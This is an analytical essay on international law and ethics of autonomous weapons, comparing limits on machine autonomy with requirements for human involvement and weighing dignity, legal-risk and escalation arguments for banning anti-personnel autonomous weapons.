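It is hard to say how much an operator must know about an attack. A person who presses a button to fire whenever a light bulb comes on is acting on a signal from a machine, but so is a fighter pilot. Horowitz and Scharre distinguish the pilot, who combines such signals with other knowledge of the weapon, the possible targets and the overall situation to judge whether the particular attack is lawful. One practical check would be to ask what information would have made the operator refuse, and whether it could have reached them in time. If no such information could have reached them, the operator is in the same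 position as the person responding to the bulb.

### The commander who cannot recall the weapon

A commander might do everything right before launching a weapon that she cannot recall. She might choose the type of target, set the search area and time limit, study recent footage and know how the weapon fails.

By ICRAC's standards she lacks control, because she cannot abort. Horowitz and Scharre would say she has it, since they argue that a trained operator controls even a "fire and forget" weapon if she understands its limitations and how it will behave in that environment. For Article 36, the answer depends on the size of the area and the length of the search. Setting parameters is not sufficient by itself, but a small area and a short time can make her knowledge good enough. Moyes adds that a system that runs for longer may need some means of stopping it. A large search area at sea may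 still be easier to understand than a smaller one on land.

For Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the commander's reasons still govern what happens if the weapon would hold its fire should, say, a school bus drive into the area. If it would attack, they do not, and her careful preparation only made such an attack unlikely.

Whether a weapon can be recalled therefore seems a poor test by itself. An artillery shell that searches a field for a few seconds and a munition that searches a district all afternoon may both be impossible to recall, but the commander can foresee far more about what the shell will do.

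### Lost links and swarms

An enemy can jam the radio link to a weapon so that its operator can no longer recall it. This matters in practice for the German armed forces, which began tactical trials of loitering munitions in 2026. According to Wiegold, the software does much of the targeting by itself and the operator only confirms the steps. If the link fails, the munition may fly its final approach without operator control.

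According to the Bundestag study, losing the ability to intervene in a weapon's operation does not in itself make human control meaningless. The study reports demands that such a weapon attack only a specific target that people identified beforehand, never anything that fits a general profile. Under these demands, it should act alone only within an extremely small radius and for an extremely short time. It should shut down or return to base when the time runs out or it leaves the area, and its behaviour should stay predictable if a sensor fails. People must also be able to establish in advance, with sufficient probability, that the attack will comply with the law.

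Most of the study's conditions limit the machine to compensate for the operator no longer being able to intervene. Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich, whom Wiegold cites, concludes that the German munitions pose no control problem if soldiers use them correctly. That seems right for a munition already diving at the tank its operator picked, but less so if the link fails while the munition is still searching for a tank.

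The study treats swarms as another special case, since even a careful supervisor may be unable to follow dozens of drones at once. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which is about drone swarms in crisis management, argues that people can still have control without directing every drone's movements. They need control over the swarm's purpose, its boundaries, any escalation and the classifications that matter morally, with intervention "where feasible". In an armed swarm, classifying something as a target is among the most morally significant classifications. If people must check each one, the swarm can act only as fast as they can check. If they need only approve the target profile beforehand, they are in much the same position as a commander who cannot recall her weapon.

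### One attack at a time, or the whole life of the weapon

The longest-running dispute is about when people must exercise control. One camp would require it in every attack, while the other would count decisions made during design, planning and command as control.

The advocacy group Article 36 bases its legal argument for human control over every attack on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The protocol places the duty to take precautions on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which means people, and it requires that the target offer a military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Moyes infers that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human judgement.

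Roff and Moyes worry that autonomy will broaden what counts as an "attack". A general might approve the destruction of all enemy armour in a province over a month and call it one attack. The expected civilian harm might look proportionate for the month, even if some of the strikes were plainly unlawful by themselves. Roff and Moyes therefore insist on human judgement at the tactical level, where soldiers carry out particular attacks, and do not accept higher-level orders as a substitute. But they admit that the limits of an attack are undefined in practice, so a state could accept a requirement for human control over every attack and still treat a whole afternoon of strikes as one.

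Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that assessments of human control should look beyond the operator. She imagines a drone that detects enemy soldiers in a vehicle in a remote area, predicts that they will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks its operator for permission to strike. The operator is still deciding when, with one second left, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco says that asking only whether the operator had control would overlook the developers who set the bounds of the drone's behaviour and the planner who authorised it to strike in remote areas.

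Trabucco also objects to each of Article 36's original elements, arguing that the law already requires attackers to gather information, that making a person authorise each engagement loses the speed that makes autonomous weapons useful, and that accountability comes after the attack and does not affect how the weapon behaves.

Her first objection is sound, although a rule can still spell out what existing law requires of someone using a particular kind of weapon. The second is about the disadvantages of control, which people who want human judgement in every attack are willing to accept. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) raises a similar objection, that building autonomous systems and then restricting them to keep humans in control seems paradoxical, and proposes the term "command" instead. The third objection overlooks designers and commanders, who, as Roff and Moyes point out, are likely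 to behave differently beforehand if they expect to face consequences.

Governments divided along similar lines at an online consultation in May 2025. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records that Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects and engages a target. Australia said the law does not necessarily require human control during those steps. France wanted human control in programming and in setting the mission's limits, with more direct control in some situations, such as the ability to deactivate the weapon where feasible. Human Rights Watch replied that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because they have to weigh civilian harm against military advantage in surroundings that change quickly.

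Some of the delegations distinguished "control" from "judgement". For Australia and the United Kingdom, judgement is deciding whether, when and how to use the weapon, and control is the set of means for governing its effects, from testing to mission limits. Control in this sense can start in a laboratory years before a war, but a judgement about a particular attack cannot, since a programmer cannot know that a bus will break down next to the target. Decisions made long beforehand can replace a later judgement only where little of legal importance is likely to change in between, as on an empty stretch of sea.

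The people who design an operator's screen have some influence on every strike the operator approves, because design affects how good the operator's later judgement is. Trabucco notes that an operator who reads that a target is 95% likely to be hostile may react differently from one who reads that there is a one-in-twenty chance it is not.

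## How the two limits differ

A cap on the machine's share of an attack does not settle the person's share, because an attack involves many decisions that people and machines can divide in different ways. Many engineers and some governments have thought of automation as a trade-off in which a person gives up every task that a machine takes over. If that were true of whole attacks, drafters would need only one of the two limits. It is true only of a single decision, such as the choice of a target, which a person has not made if a program made it.

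### One scale

The best-known version of the idea is a list of ten levels that the engineers Sheridan and Verplank published in 1978. Shneiderman (2020) reproduces the list in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* to criticise it. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the person afterwards, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

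US policy sorts weapons in a similar way. The Pentagon's categories depend mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, not on how sophisticated the weapon is (Congressional Research Service, 2026). A weapon that engages only the targets an operator has selected is "semi-autonomous". That category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves after launch.

Such a scale describes reasonably well who does what at one moment, but it measures human control poorly. If one operator has two seconds to veto an attack and another has twenty minutes, both systems are at level 6, although only the second operator has time to examine the target properly. The level also does not depend on whether the operator knows how the weapon works.

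Another weakness of the scale is that it gives one number to several jobs. Later researchers, including Sheridan, separated four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Software can do nearly all of one stage and none of another. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, also point out that automation changes people's work rather than simply replacing them. An officer who used to search aerial photographs for tanks may now check a program's finds, a job she may do worse.

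Sheridan himself said in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. In 2012 a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for planning new systems.

### Two axes

Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, prefers a graph with automation on one axis and human control on the other, so that designers can aim for a lot of both. A modern camera focuses by itself, but the photographer still decides what to photograph. Bicycles and pianos have little automation and a lot of human control. Airbags and pacemakers have a lot of automation and little human control, because nobody has time to step in.

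He also groups defensive weapon systems with airbags, and land mines with clocks and mousetraps, which are low in both automation and human control. On a single scale, a mine's low automation would imply high human control, which is plainly wrong for a mine buried years ago.

The mine is a weaker counterexample to the one-scale view than it appears. Shneiderman rates it low on automation because it is a simple device, but an autonomy ceiling limits what a weapon does without a person. By that measure a mine is extremely autonomous, since it can lie in a field for years and then explode without anyone deciding that it should. If lawyers relabel the automation axis as autonomy in this sense, the mine has high autonomy and low human control, which fits the one-scale view.

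The camera is also an imperfect model for weapons. It combines high automation with high control because the camera and the photographer do different jobs. A drone can work the same way if software flies it and steadies the aim while a soldier picks the target. But the legal debate is about identifying, selecting and engaging targets, and automating those tasks does reduce human control. If a munition picks one of five trucks, the soldier has not made that choice, though she may still have made others, such as the type of truck, the valley and the half-hour in which the munition could search.

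The graph is most useful for showing that things can go wrong in two ways, which *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) calls over-automation and over-control. Shneiderman's main example of over-automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner whose automatic flight-control system contributed to fatal crashes. The designers were so sure of the system that they left it out of the manual, and the pilots had no training in overriding it. A ceiling on how far the software could push the nose down might have helped on its own, and so might a human-involvement requirement that pilots know about the software and be able to override it.

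His examples of too much human control include drunk drivers and train drivers who take curves too fast. Engineers deal with both by letting a machine override the person. A rule that a ship's crew must approve every shot at incoming missiles would also give people too much control.

### Software as a means of control

A 2018 post on the ICRC's law blog, which does not speak for the organisation, goes further than Shneiderman and argues that "autonomous control is human control". People write the software that determines when a weapon should attack, so barring malfunctions, the weapon carries out a process that humans specified. An army therefore chooses between having somebody decide "live" and using a procedure that somebody defined earlier. On this view, meaningful human control means whatever human or technical measures keep an operation within the law and the commander's intentions,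 and it may not require a person in or on the loop.

A general limit on automation would rule out useful functions along with dangerous ones. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari describes the Harpy, a loitering munition that hunts radars and breaks off its attack if the radar stops emitting. Breaking off requires no action by an operator, and it brings the weapon closer to doing what its users wanted.

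But this argument is too broad. Every program has an author, so every autonomous weapon would count as under human control until it malfunctioned, even one that spent a week searching a city for vans. A reader of the post asked how programmers could control a weapon that keeps learning, and was told that developers would have to restrict in advance what it could learn. That restriction is an autonomy ceiling, so even on this account, people may have to limit a machine's autonomy to keep control of it.

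The post also distinguishes control from involvement. Some reasons for involving people, such as respect for the dignity of those under attack, are unrelated to controlling the weapon. The post suggests that readers who find such reasons persuasive could treat a minimum of human involvement as a separate requirement.

In September 2026, the phrase "human judgement and control" in the UN text became "control and human judgment". With "human" attached only to "judgment", a state could try to argue, much as the 2018 post does, that good software supplies the control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same session, had recommended attaching "human" to both words. Greece preferred the old wording but said, according to a UN transcript, that it could accept the new one because the text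 made clear that humans exercise the control. Turkey said, according to the UN transcript of 4 September, that it did not read the phrase as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

### A test for sorting rules

To sort a rule, ask what evidence would establish a breach: a fact about the machine or its task, or a fact about people.

One way to apply the test is to vary the people and the machine separately. If putting a better or worse informed person in charge could change whether the rule permits the attack, with the weapon, its settings and the attack unchanged, the rule requires human involvement. If changing the machine or its task could change the answer, with the people and their knowledge unchanged, the rule limits machine autonomy, and some rules do both.

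The Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy, illustrates the difference because it has two modes. According to the manufacturer, an operator watches a video feed, approves the strike and can stop it up to the last moment. The company also offers "fully autonomous" operation, which Kayser (2021), in *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems*, thinks most likely means attacking without approval. A ban on weapons that are able to select and attack targets alone would cover the Mini Harpy even if an army never used the autonomous mode. A rule that a person must examine each target would permit it in the approval mode, provided that the operator actually did so. An inspector could find the autonomous mode by studying the weapon, but would need other evidence to establish whether the operator had examined each target.

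A rule worded as a ban can either limit machine autonomy or require human involvement. Human Rights Watch has asked the Geneva group for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for another on systems that "inherently lack meaningful human control". The ban on targeting people limits machine autonomy. A treaty that forbade the use of weapons without meaningful human control would instead require human involvement. To prove a breach, an investigator would have to show, for example, that the operator did not understand the weapon or knew nothing about the area. Similarly, inspecting an aircraft does not show whether its pilot has broken a law against flying without a licence.

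Article 36's *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* welcomes a structure that combines a duty to ensure control with a prohibition that applies when control is missing. An investigator would need the same kind of evidence for both, although they are worded differently.

The word "inherently" in the Human Rights Watch proposal brings it close to a ceiling on unpredictability in some cases. A weapon might be beyond the control of any operator, however well informed, perhaps because its targeting software keeps changing in flight. The fault would then be in the design, and replacing the operator would make no difference.

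Conversely, a cap on area or duration can look like a limit on machine autonomy but work as a requirement for human involvement. In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS wanted states to ensure that those responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, "including by limiting" the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. These caps are there to help the commander foresee what will happen. A numerical cap would still limit autonomy, but the draft gives no figures, so the only way to tell whether an area was small enough is to ask whether the people responsible could foresee the effects there.

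Lawyers disagree about how much such caps can achieve. On Sari's reading, strict limits on targets, time and area are meant to make the ICRC's demand for a legal judgement at activation realistic. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the user cannot finish the job that early. He divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks:

- gathering information about it;
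- assessing how reliable the information is;
- deciding what the target is in law;
- confirming that this particular person or object is the one to attack.

A user can decide in advance that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets. But before the weapon has detected an object, she cannot confirm that the object is a launcher rather than an ice-cream van, to use Sari's example. Sari concludes that the law must allow machines to do part of the verifying. If people had to make every legal determination themselves before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, and the ICRC does not claim that.

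Sari's objection is strongest for large areas. Suppose a commander has watched one square kilometre on live video and seen three launchers and nothing else. If she sends a munition that can search only that square kilometre for five minutes, she has nearly confirmed the particular targets herself. If the munition can search a hundred square kilometres, she can confirm only the category of target. A tight cap on search area and time can therefore do much to make human judgement possible, though in this case only because she also watched the video.

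One of Sari's suggestions is to program the weapon to disengage whenever an attack would raise legal questions beyond its abilities. He admits this would make the weapon less useful, since it would have to hold fire whenever civilians or civilian property were at risk. By the test above, such a rule would be another autonomy ceiling.

### Four cases

The table compares two possible limits on machine autonomy with a requirement that whoever launches or approves an attack understand the system, know the situation and have time to judge it. The first limit forbids machines to select and engage targets on their own. The second allows this only against objects that are military by nature, in a small area and for a short time.

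| Case | No selecting and engaging alone | Limited targets, area and time | Human-involvement requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in defence gun | Fails | Passes | Passes if the crew knows the gun and the airspace |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Fails | Passes on targets, probably fails on area and time | Usually fails |
| Drone that completes its attack after losing its link | Passes if a person chose the target | Passes if the target is military by nature | Passes, unless the rule also requires a working abort |
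| Software-made target list that a hurried analyst approves | Passes | Does not apply | Fails |

The gun in the first row could be the Phalanx, which the United States and more than twenty other countries have adopted. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, quotes the US Navy's description of it as performing its own search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and "kill assessment". That description seems to put the gun above the stricter ceiling. According to Sari, however, the United Kingdom argued in 2018 that such a gun detects targets from parameters its controller has set and does not both detect and select them by its own reasoning. So even a rule about the machine can lead to argument if the drafters leave "select" undefined.

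The gun satisfies the looser limit because it stays on the ship and fires at missiles and military aircraft. That limit would not protect a friendly fighter jet, which is military by nature whoever owns it. Shneiderman notes that the Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft during the Iraq War. In such cases, the crew's knowledge of who is flying nearby matters more than any limit on target types. Shneiderman rates defensive weapons low on human control because there is no time to intervene, while Horowitz and Scharre count them as controlled because trained people decide when and how to use them.

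The original Harpy is a loitering munition that an army can launch into an area without knowing where any radar is. Saxon observes that the last human decision is to launch the missile, not to judge a target. The manufacturer told him in 2015 that there is "always a man-in-the-loop", but its promotional material described a weapon that loiters for many hours and attacks radars autonomously over a wide area. Air-defence radars are military by nature, so the Harpy passes the test for targets. But an officer who does not know where the radars are can hardly know who lives near them. She might meet the human-involvement requirement if she had recent pictures of the only radar in a small search area. The Harpy would still fail the stricter ceiling on autonomy, because it works the same way however much she knows.

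In the lost-link case, an operator watching a video feed picks one tank and orders a drone to attack it, and the enemy jams the signal eight seconds before impact. The drone is semi-autonomous on this mission under the US categories because a person chose the target. The UN definition also excludes systems whose users have determined the specific target. The operator's information is only eight seconds old at impact, but if a bus pulls up beside the tank in that time, she cannot stop the attack. The drone would therefore fail a rule that required a working abort.

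If the drone loses sight of the tank and abandons the attack, the operator's choice still determines what it can hit. If it looks for another tank instead, it is selecting a target by itself and exceeds the stricter ceiling. Sari notes that the distinction between homing and autonomous weapons becomes less clear when a homing weapon's settings let it pursue any member of a class within a search area. A ceiling on capability would forbid a drone built to search again, even when the link held.

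The target list is the hardest case for the one-scale view. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), by the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions Israeli systems that "bank" targets in advance. Suppose, with invented figures, that such a system proposes 400 targets and an analyst must review them in an eight-hour shift, which gives her 72 seconds for each. If a proper check takes twenty minutes, she has time for only 24. She approves all 400, and pilots then drop ordinary bombs on them.

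No machine in this case selects and engages a target alone, so the limits on targets that the ICRC proposes for autonomous weapons would not apply, and the target list could include people and their homes. The arrangement is at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale because nothing happens until a person approves it. A defence gun whose crew can only veto its shots is at level 6, which ranks as less human control, even though the crew may know every aircraft in the area and the analyst has hardly had time to read the names on the list.

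The four stages describe the problem better. The software gathered and analysed the information and in effect made the choice, which people then carried out. The drone that lost its link was carrying out a choice made by a person.

Drafters could also set a ceiling for target lists. For example, they might forbid software from proposing more than 24 targets per analyst per shift. This would give analysts time to check the targets but would not require them to do so.

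## Reasons to ban some uses even under human control

An argument for limiting what a machine may do has to hold even when the people in charge have done everything well, because otherwise requiring human involvement would be enough. Suppose a commander has watched 300 metres of enemy trench on live video for an hour and has seen only soldiers there. She sends a drone that will attack any armed person it finds in the trench over the next ten minutes, and she keeps watching and can abort the attack. She knows more about her targets than many artillery officers do. The ICRC's proposed ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would still forbid the attack, so its supporters need a reason that applies even in this case.

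### Dignity

The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that people must not hand over the decision to kill. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2017), in *The ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems*, reconstruct his argument roughly as follows:

- killing a person is justifiable only if it is not arbitrary;
- it is arbitrary unless the killer bases it on a considered and informed decision;
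- only a human can make such a decision, because only a human can appreciate the value of a life and what its loss means;
- when a machine picks the person to kill, no human makes that decision.

If all this is right, the killing is unjustified even when the machine picks a lawful target and harms nobody else.

Asaro argues from the duties of the killer, while Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who served as the UN's expert on unlawful killings, started from the rights of the person killed. In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns (2017) first asked whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law, but held that dignity matters as well. In his view, people have a right to be treated as complete and unique human beings, above all when their lives are at stake. Someone facing a soldier can appeal to the soldier's humanity, even if it does no good,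 but someone facing an autonomous weapon cannot, because its makers decided earlier, with rules about hypothetical people.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) says that the algorithms in autonomous weapons reduce people to data points. In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, called the targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that we must not cross".

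If dignity rules out the drone, it seems to rule out a great deal of ordinary artillery too. An artillery shell does not deliberate either, and nobody can plead with it. Asaro could reply that the gunner deliberated before firing, but the commander who sent the drone also deliberated. Neither the commander nor a gunner who shells the same trench decides which of the soldiers in it will be hit. Heyns's version has the same difficulty, since soldiers under a barrage have nobody to appeal to.

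Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which also kill without deliberating. The ICRC attributes the ban to the mines' indiscriminate effects, so the ban is a weaker precedent for the dignity argument than it would be if states had acted out of concern for dignity.

The dignity argument is more convincing for a drone that roams a town all day looking for armed men, because nobody has considered any of the particular deaths it will cause. But an adequate human-involvement requirement would already forbid that attack. It is unclear what dignity adds to such a requirement, partly because people define human dignity differently, as Amanda Sharkey (2018) shows in a review of these arguments.

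Human rights law offers the argument some support. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, held that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life. This condition falls short of a ban, and the committee did not say what would satisfy it.

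### The freedom not to fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, try to avoid the usual dispute about whether machines can obey the law. They assume that machines may obey it better than soldiers do, and still find something wrong. Their argument runs like this:

- IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them;
- a soldier may therefore spare an enemy for any reason, or for none;
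- this freedom is part of the soldier's dignity, and it gives the enemy some hope of surviving;
- once a weapon attacks with nobody able to intervene, the freedom and the hope are gone.

The main example comes from George Orwell, who fought in the Spanish Civil War. He had a chance to shoot at an enemy soldier running along the top of a trench, but did not feel like it because the man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law would have allowed the shot, and a machine that fired at every lawful target would have taken it.

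Others have read such stories as evidence that war needs compassion. One objection is that soldiers also act out of anger and cruelty, so Shany and Shereshevsky instead value the choice itself, even when someone holds fire on a whim. This answers the objection but makes it harder to see why the choice is so valuable. A shepherd whom soldiers might mistake for a fighter would presumably prefer an accurate machine to a less accurate soldier who might feel merciful.

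Shany and Shereshevsky accept that a dramatic improvement over human performance could outweigh their argument, but they would put the burden of proof on the state that wants the weapon, ideally during the weapon's legal review. They also concede that the argument would weaken if machines could imitate human restraint, though they saw few concrete plans for such machines. An army may not need such a machine, because it could set the target profile more narrowly than the law requires, so that the weapon attacks only people holding a rifle. That would have saved the man with the trousers, but nobody would have chosen to spare him in particular, which is a point Shany and Shereshevsky make about programmed mercy in general.

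They use "meaningful human control" to mean that a person can intervene in the targeting decision at some point during the engagement. The commander watching the trench can do that if the drone gives her time. Their argument therefore does not forbid her attack, though it would forbid her to launch the same drone and walk away. It supports a strict requirement for human involvement rather than a ban on a class of targets.

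Shany and Shereshevsky are strict about when a person must be able to choose, but they accept a merely formal ability to refuse. Their argument therefore does not cover software that only recommends targets. An analyst with 72 seconds for each name on a machine-made list can formally refuse every one, but this should give the people on the list little reassurance.

### Surrender, wounds and mistaken identity

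The ICRC's position paper also argues from the difficulty of obeying the law, separately from ethics. Whether soldiers may attack a person depends on who the person is, what they are doing and sometimes why. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps their protection from attack, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it while taking part in the hostilities. The two thefts look the same to a sensor. Wounded soldiers can also be hard to recognise, because they may lie unconscious, wave their arms incoherently in pain, or move towards the enemy's lines to surrender and get treatment.

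No stored profile can cover every sign that someone is protected from attack. The ICRC therefore finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which using such weapons against people would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It adds that using them in large numbers could breach the rule against fighting so as to leave no survivors. If a swarm cannot recognise that people are wounded or surrendering, it may keep striking them until no one survives.

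The commander with one drone is the hardest case for this argument, because she can press the abort button when she sees a white flag. She could not do this in time with forty drones that each need only a second or two to pick a target. The ICRC's claim is about risk, so it allows for exceptions like hers. The argument for a ban without exceptions is that such cases are rare and that armies would apply any exception too broadly. The ICRC also points out that states have often banned weapons whose use the general rules would not forbid in every situation.

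It cites the bans on exploding bullets, blinding lasers and fragments that X-rays cannot detect as precedents for protecting people more than objects. But states banned these weapons because of the injuries they cause, and an autonomous drone may fire ordinary bullets. The ban on anti-personnel mines is therefore the only close precedent.

### Would a better machine save lives?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin is the best-known advocate of the opposite view. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, he and others expect autonomous weapons to aim more accurately than soldiers and to fire more cautiously, because a machine has no need to protect itself. It also feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. If they are right, a ban would lead to more deaths, including among the wounded and surrendering soldiers the ICRC wants to protect.

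Some of the early replies are outdated. Amoroso and Tamburrini quote a 2011 remark that drones could not tell a sleeping dog from a bush. Image recognition is now far better, so the remark cannot justify a permanent rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini themselves recognise that if machines merely cannot obey the law yet, that supports a moratorium until they can. Working out what people intend is harder than recognising what they are, but nobody has shown that machines will never be able to do it.

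A better reply is that many of the advantages Arkin claims for autonomous weapons do not require autonomy. A remote-controlled drone also keeps its operator out of danger. Software that can recognise a wounded soldier could block an operator's shot instead of choosing the targets, so a person would still decide whether to attack. Such a system would be slower than an autonomous weapon and would still need a radio link.

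Accuracy in each attack also does not settle how much harm a weapon does overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that soldiers wrongly hit a protected person in 4 of every 100 attacks, and machines in 1 of every 100:

- if the army carries out 100 attacks either way, soldiers hit four protected people and machines hit one;
- if machines make attacking so cheap and safe that the army carries out 1,000 attacks, they hit ten.

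The machines lose their advantage once they lead to more than four times as many attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini make the same point more generally, arguing that the case for accurate machines depends on everything outside the battlefield staying the same. Nobody has real figures for either quantity, so Arkin's argument makes the ICRC's conditional without refuting it. If a machine proved better than soldiers at recognising surrender, and armies did not attack more often, the ICRC's legal argument for a ban would be much weaker.

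Human Rights Watch admits that soldiers and police officers violate rights too, "sometimes egregiously", but argues that people can also respect rights and understand the consequences when they do not. That is a reason to want people involved, but it does not address any deaths that a more accurate machine would have avoided.

### Police, dictators and armed groups

Soldiers whose ruler orders them to fire on their own people may refuse, as even hardened troops have done, but machines have no emotions and would carry out the order. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite both Human Rights Watch and the lawyer Marco Sassòli for this point. Even good human control would not prevent such an attack, because the person in control is the one ordering it.

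In an August 2026 paper, the ICRC warns that police forces may adopt weapons that armies developed for war. Human rights law generally allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A police officer can try to calm someone down, but Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could do so effectively. The group also fears that people may panic when they face a robot, and that the robot may mistake their panic for a threat. Biased training data could make such mistakes more common for people of colour and people with disabilities. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) reports that concern about algorithmic bias had already drawn more attention to the targeting of people.

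Machines that can target people already exist. The South Korean company DoDAAM designed the Super aEgis II gun turret for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. Amoroso and Tamburrini describe a supervised mode, in which the gun needs a person's command to fire, and an unsupervised mode, in which it tracks intruders and can fire on them without a command. Someone crossing the zone may be an infiltrator or a defector. The ICRC says that armies currently use autonomous weapons against objects and not people. That may be mostly true, but the turret shows that a ban would come after the technology.

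The ICRC also fears that armed groups will acquire or modify such weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that this risk alone justifies a full ban, because states could agree on special controls to keep the weapons from these groups. But the controls would have to work while armies built and stored the weapons in large numbers. A ban would leave fewer of them to steal or sell, although armed groups could still build simple ones.

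### A ban that rivals ignore

States that obey a ban may have to fight states that do not. The ICRC admits that anti-personnel mines have not been completely eliminated because military powers have been reluctant to give them up before their potential enemies do. The same could easily happen with autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2021) names ten governments that jointly proposed banning anti-personnel autonomous weapons, none of them a leading military power. Seven are Latin American, and the others are Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone.

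The ICRC replies that the most successful bans came before anyone had used the weapon in battle, citing the 1868 declaration against exploding bullets and the ban on blinding lasers. Those bans may also have succeeded because armies had little need of the weapons. The mine ban is in some ways more encouraging, because the number of mine victims has fallen greatly since states adopted it, even though several military powers never joined.

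A state that obeyed a ban on using autonomous weapons to target people could still use them to shoot down drones that attack its soldiers, because drones are objects. But it would be at a real disadvantage against infantry, especially where jamming made remote control impossible. This disadvantage would matter more in some wars than in others, and most to a country facing a much larger army.

The appeals in 2026 were urgent because an early ban may have an advantage. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that in August Guterres and Spoljaric again asked governments to ban both unpredictable and anti-personnel autonomous weapons. After the November conference failed to agree on a clear mandate for negotiations, the ICRC law blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (3 December 2026) renewed the call for a specific ban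 on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

### The people inside the tank

A ban on anti-personnel weapons would do less than the title of that post suggests, because an autonomous weapon could still destroy a tank with four people in it or a warship with two hundred. It is hard to see why a machine may kill the tank's driver if it must not kill the soldier walking beside the tank.

The dignity argument does not justify the difference. The driver's life is worth as much as the other soldier's, and he is no more able to appeal to anyone. Anyone who accepts the argument should therefore support a ban on autonomous attacks against anything with people inside, which would leave only targets such as missiles, drones and unstaffed radars. The same conclusion follows from Shany and Shereshevsky's argument when nobody can intervene, because a gunner is as free to spare a tank's crew as a man on foot.

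The ICRC's practical argument is stronger. A tank is usually a lawful target whatever its crew are thinking, and it is much easier to tell from a civilian object than a fighter is from a farmer. Crew members who want to surrender can leave the tank, and a weapon that searches for tanks will not follow them. The distinction is still imperfect, because a troop carrier taking wounded soldiers away from the front can look much the same from above as one bringing fresh soldiers to it. But if the purpose of the ban is to keep machines from making the hardest judgements, it can reasonably treat people on foot and tanks differently.

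### Speed and accidental war

Autonomous weapons could also start a fight that nobody ordered. The physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer made this case in a 2017 article on strategic stability. Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise similar warnings from the campaign group ICRAC. The argument has these steps:

- autonomous weapons react faster than people can;
- when two forces that rely on them meet, each side's weapons respond to the other's in ways that nobody can fully predict;
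- an error or a cyberattack can therefore set off an exchange of fire before a commander can stop it;
- the fear of losing such an exchange gives each side a reason to build more weapons and to strike first.

Suppose two navies patrol a strait with armed drone boats. One boat mistakes a sharp turn for the start of an attack and fires, and the others join in. A minute later, a dozen boats are sinking. Nobody has died, but the two governments have to decide whether they are at war. The usual requirements for human involvement would not have prevented the clash, because each commander may have fully understood her own boats but neither knew the other side's software. Requiring a person to approve every shot might have prevented it, but that would limit what the boats may do alone.

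However, the two governments in the same example may find it easier to back down after losing only machines than after losing sailors.

A related worry is that leaders will go to war more readily when they think fewer of their own soldiers are at risk (UN News, 2023). Amoroso and Tamburrini point to 2013, when the American and British governments dropped plans to attack Syria, apparently because the public and legislators opposed the attack. The example does not support their point very well, because the planned air and missile strikes would have put few Western soldiers in danger and people objected anyway. Missiles and remote-controlled drones already let governments attack at little risk to their own troops, so it is unclear how much autonomy would add to the problem.

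Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that the danger to peace outweighs any lives that accurate machines would save on the battlefield. They acknowledge that they are comparing expected consequences, since armies then used only fairly simple autonomous weapons, and they estimate neither the size of the danger nor the number of lives saved. In their worst case, fast swarms destroy a country's nuclear weapons before it can respond. This possibility is a reason to be very cautious about some swarms, but hardly a reason to be as cautious about a gun that protects a ship.

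They also accept that defensive systems such as Iron Dome, which Israel uses to shoot down rockets, need not be destabilising, and that restrictions short of a complete ban might deal with the rest. For example, states could limit the range and number of offensive weapons or keep them away from disputed borders.

### How much the arguments would ban

None of these arguments justifies a ban on all autonomous attacks. The escalation argument applies most widely because it holds even when both sides have only machines in the field, but it supports limits on fast offensive weapons, not on every ship's gun. The ICRC's practical argument supports a ban on targeting people. The dignity argument, if it is sound, supports a wider ban that also covers targeting crewed vehicles.

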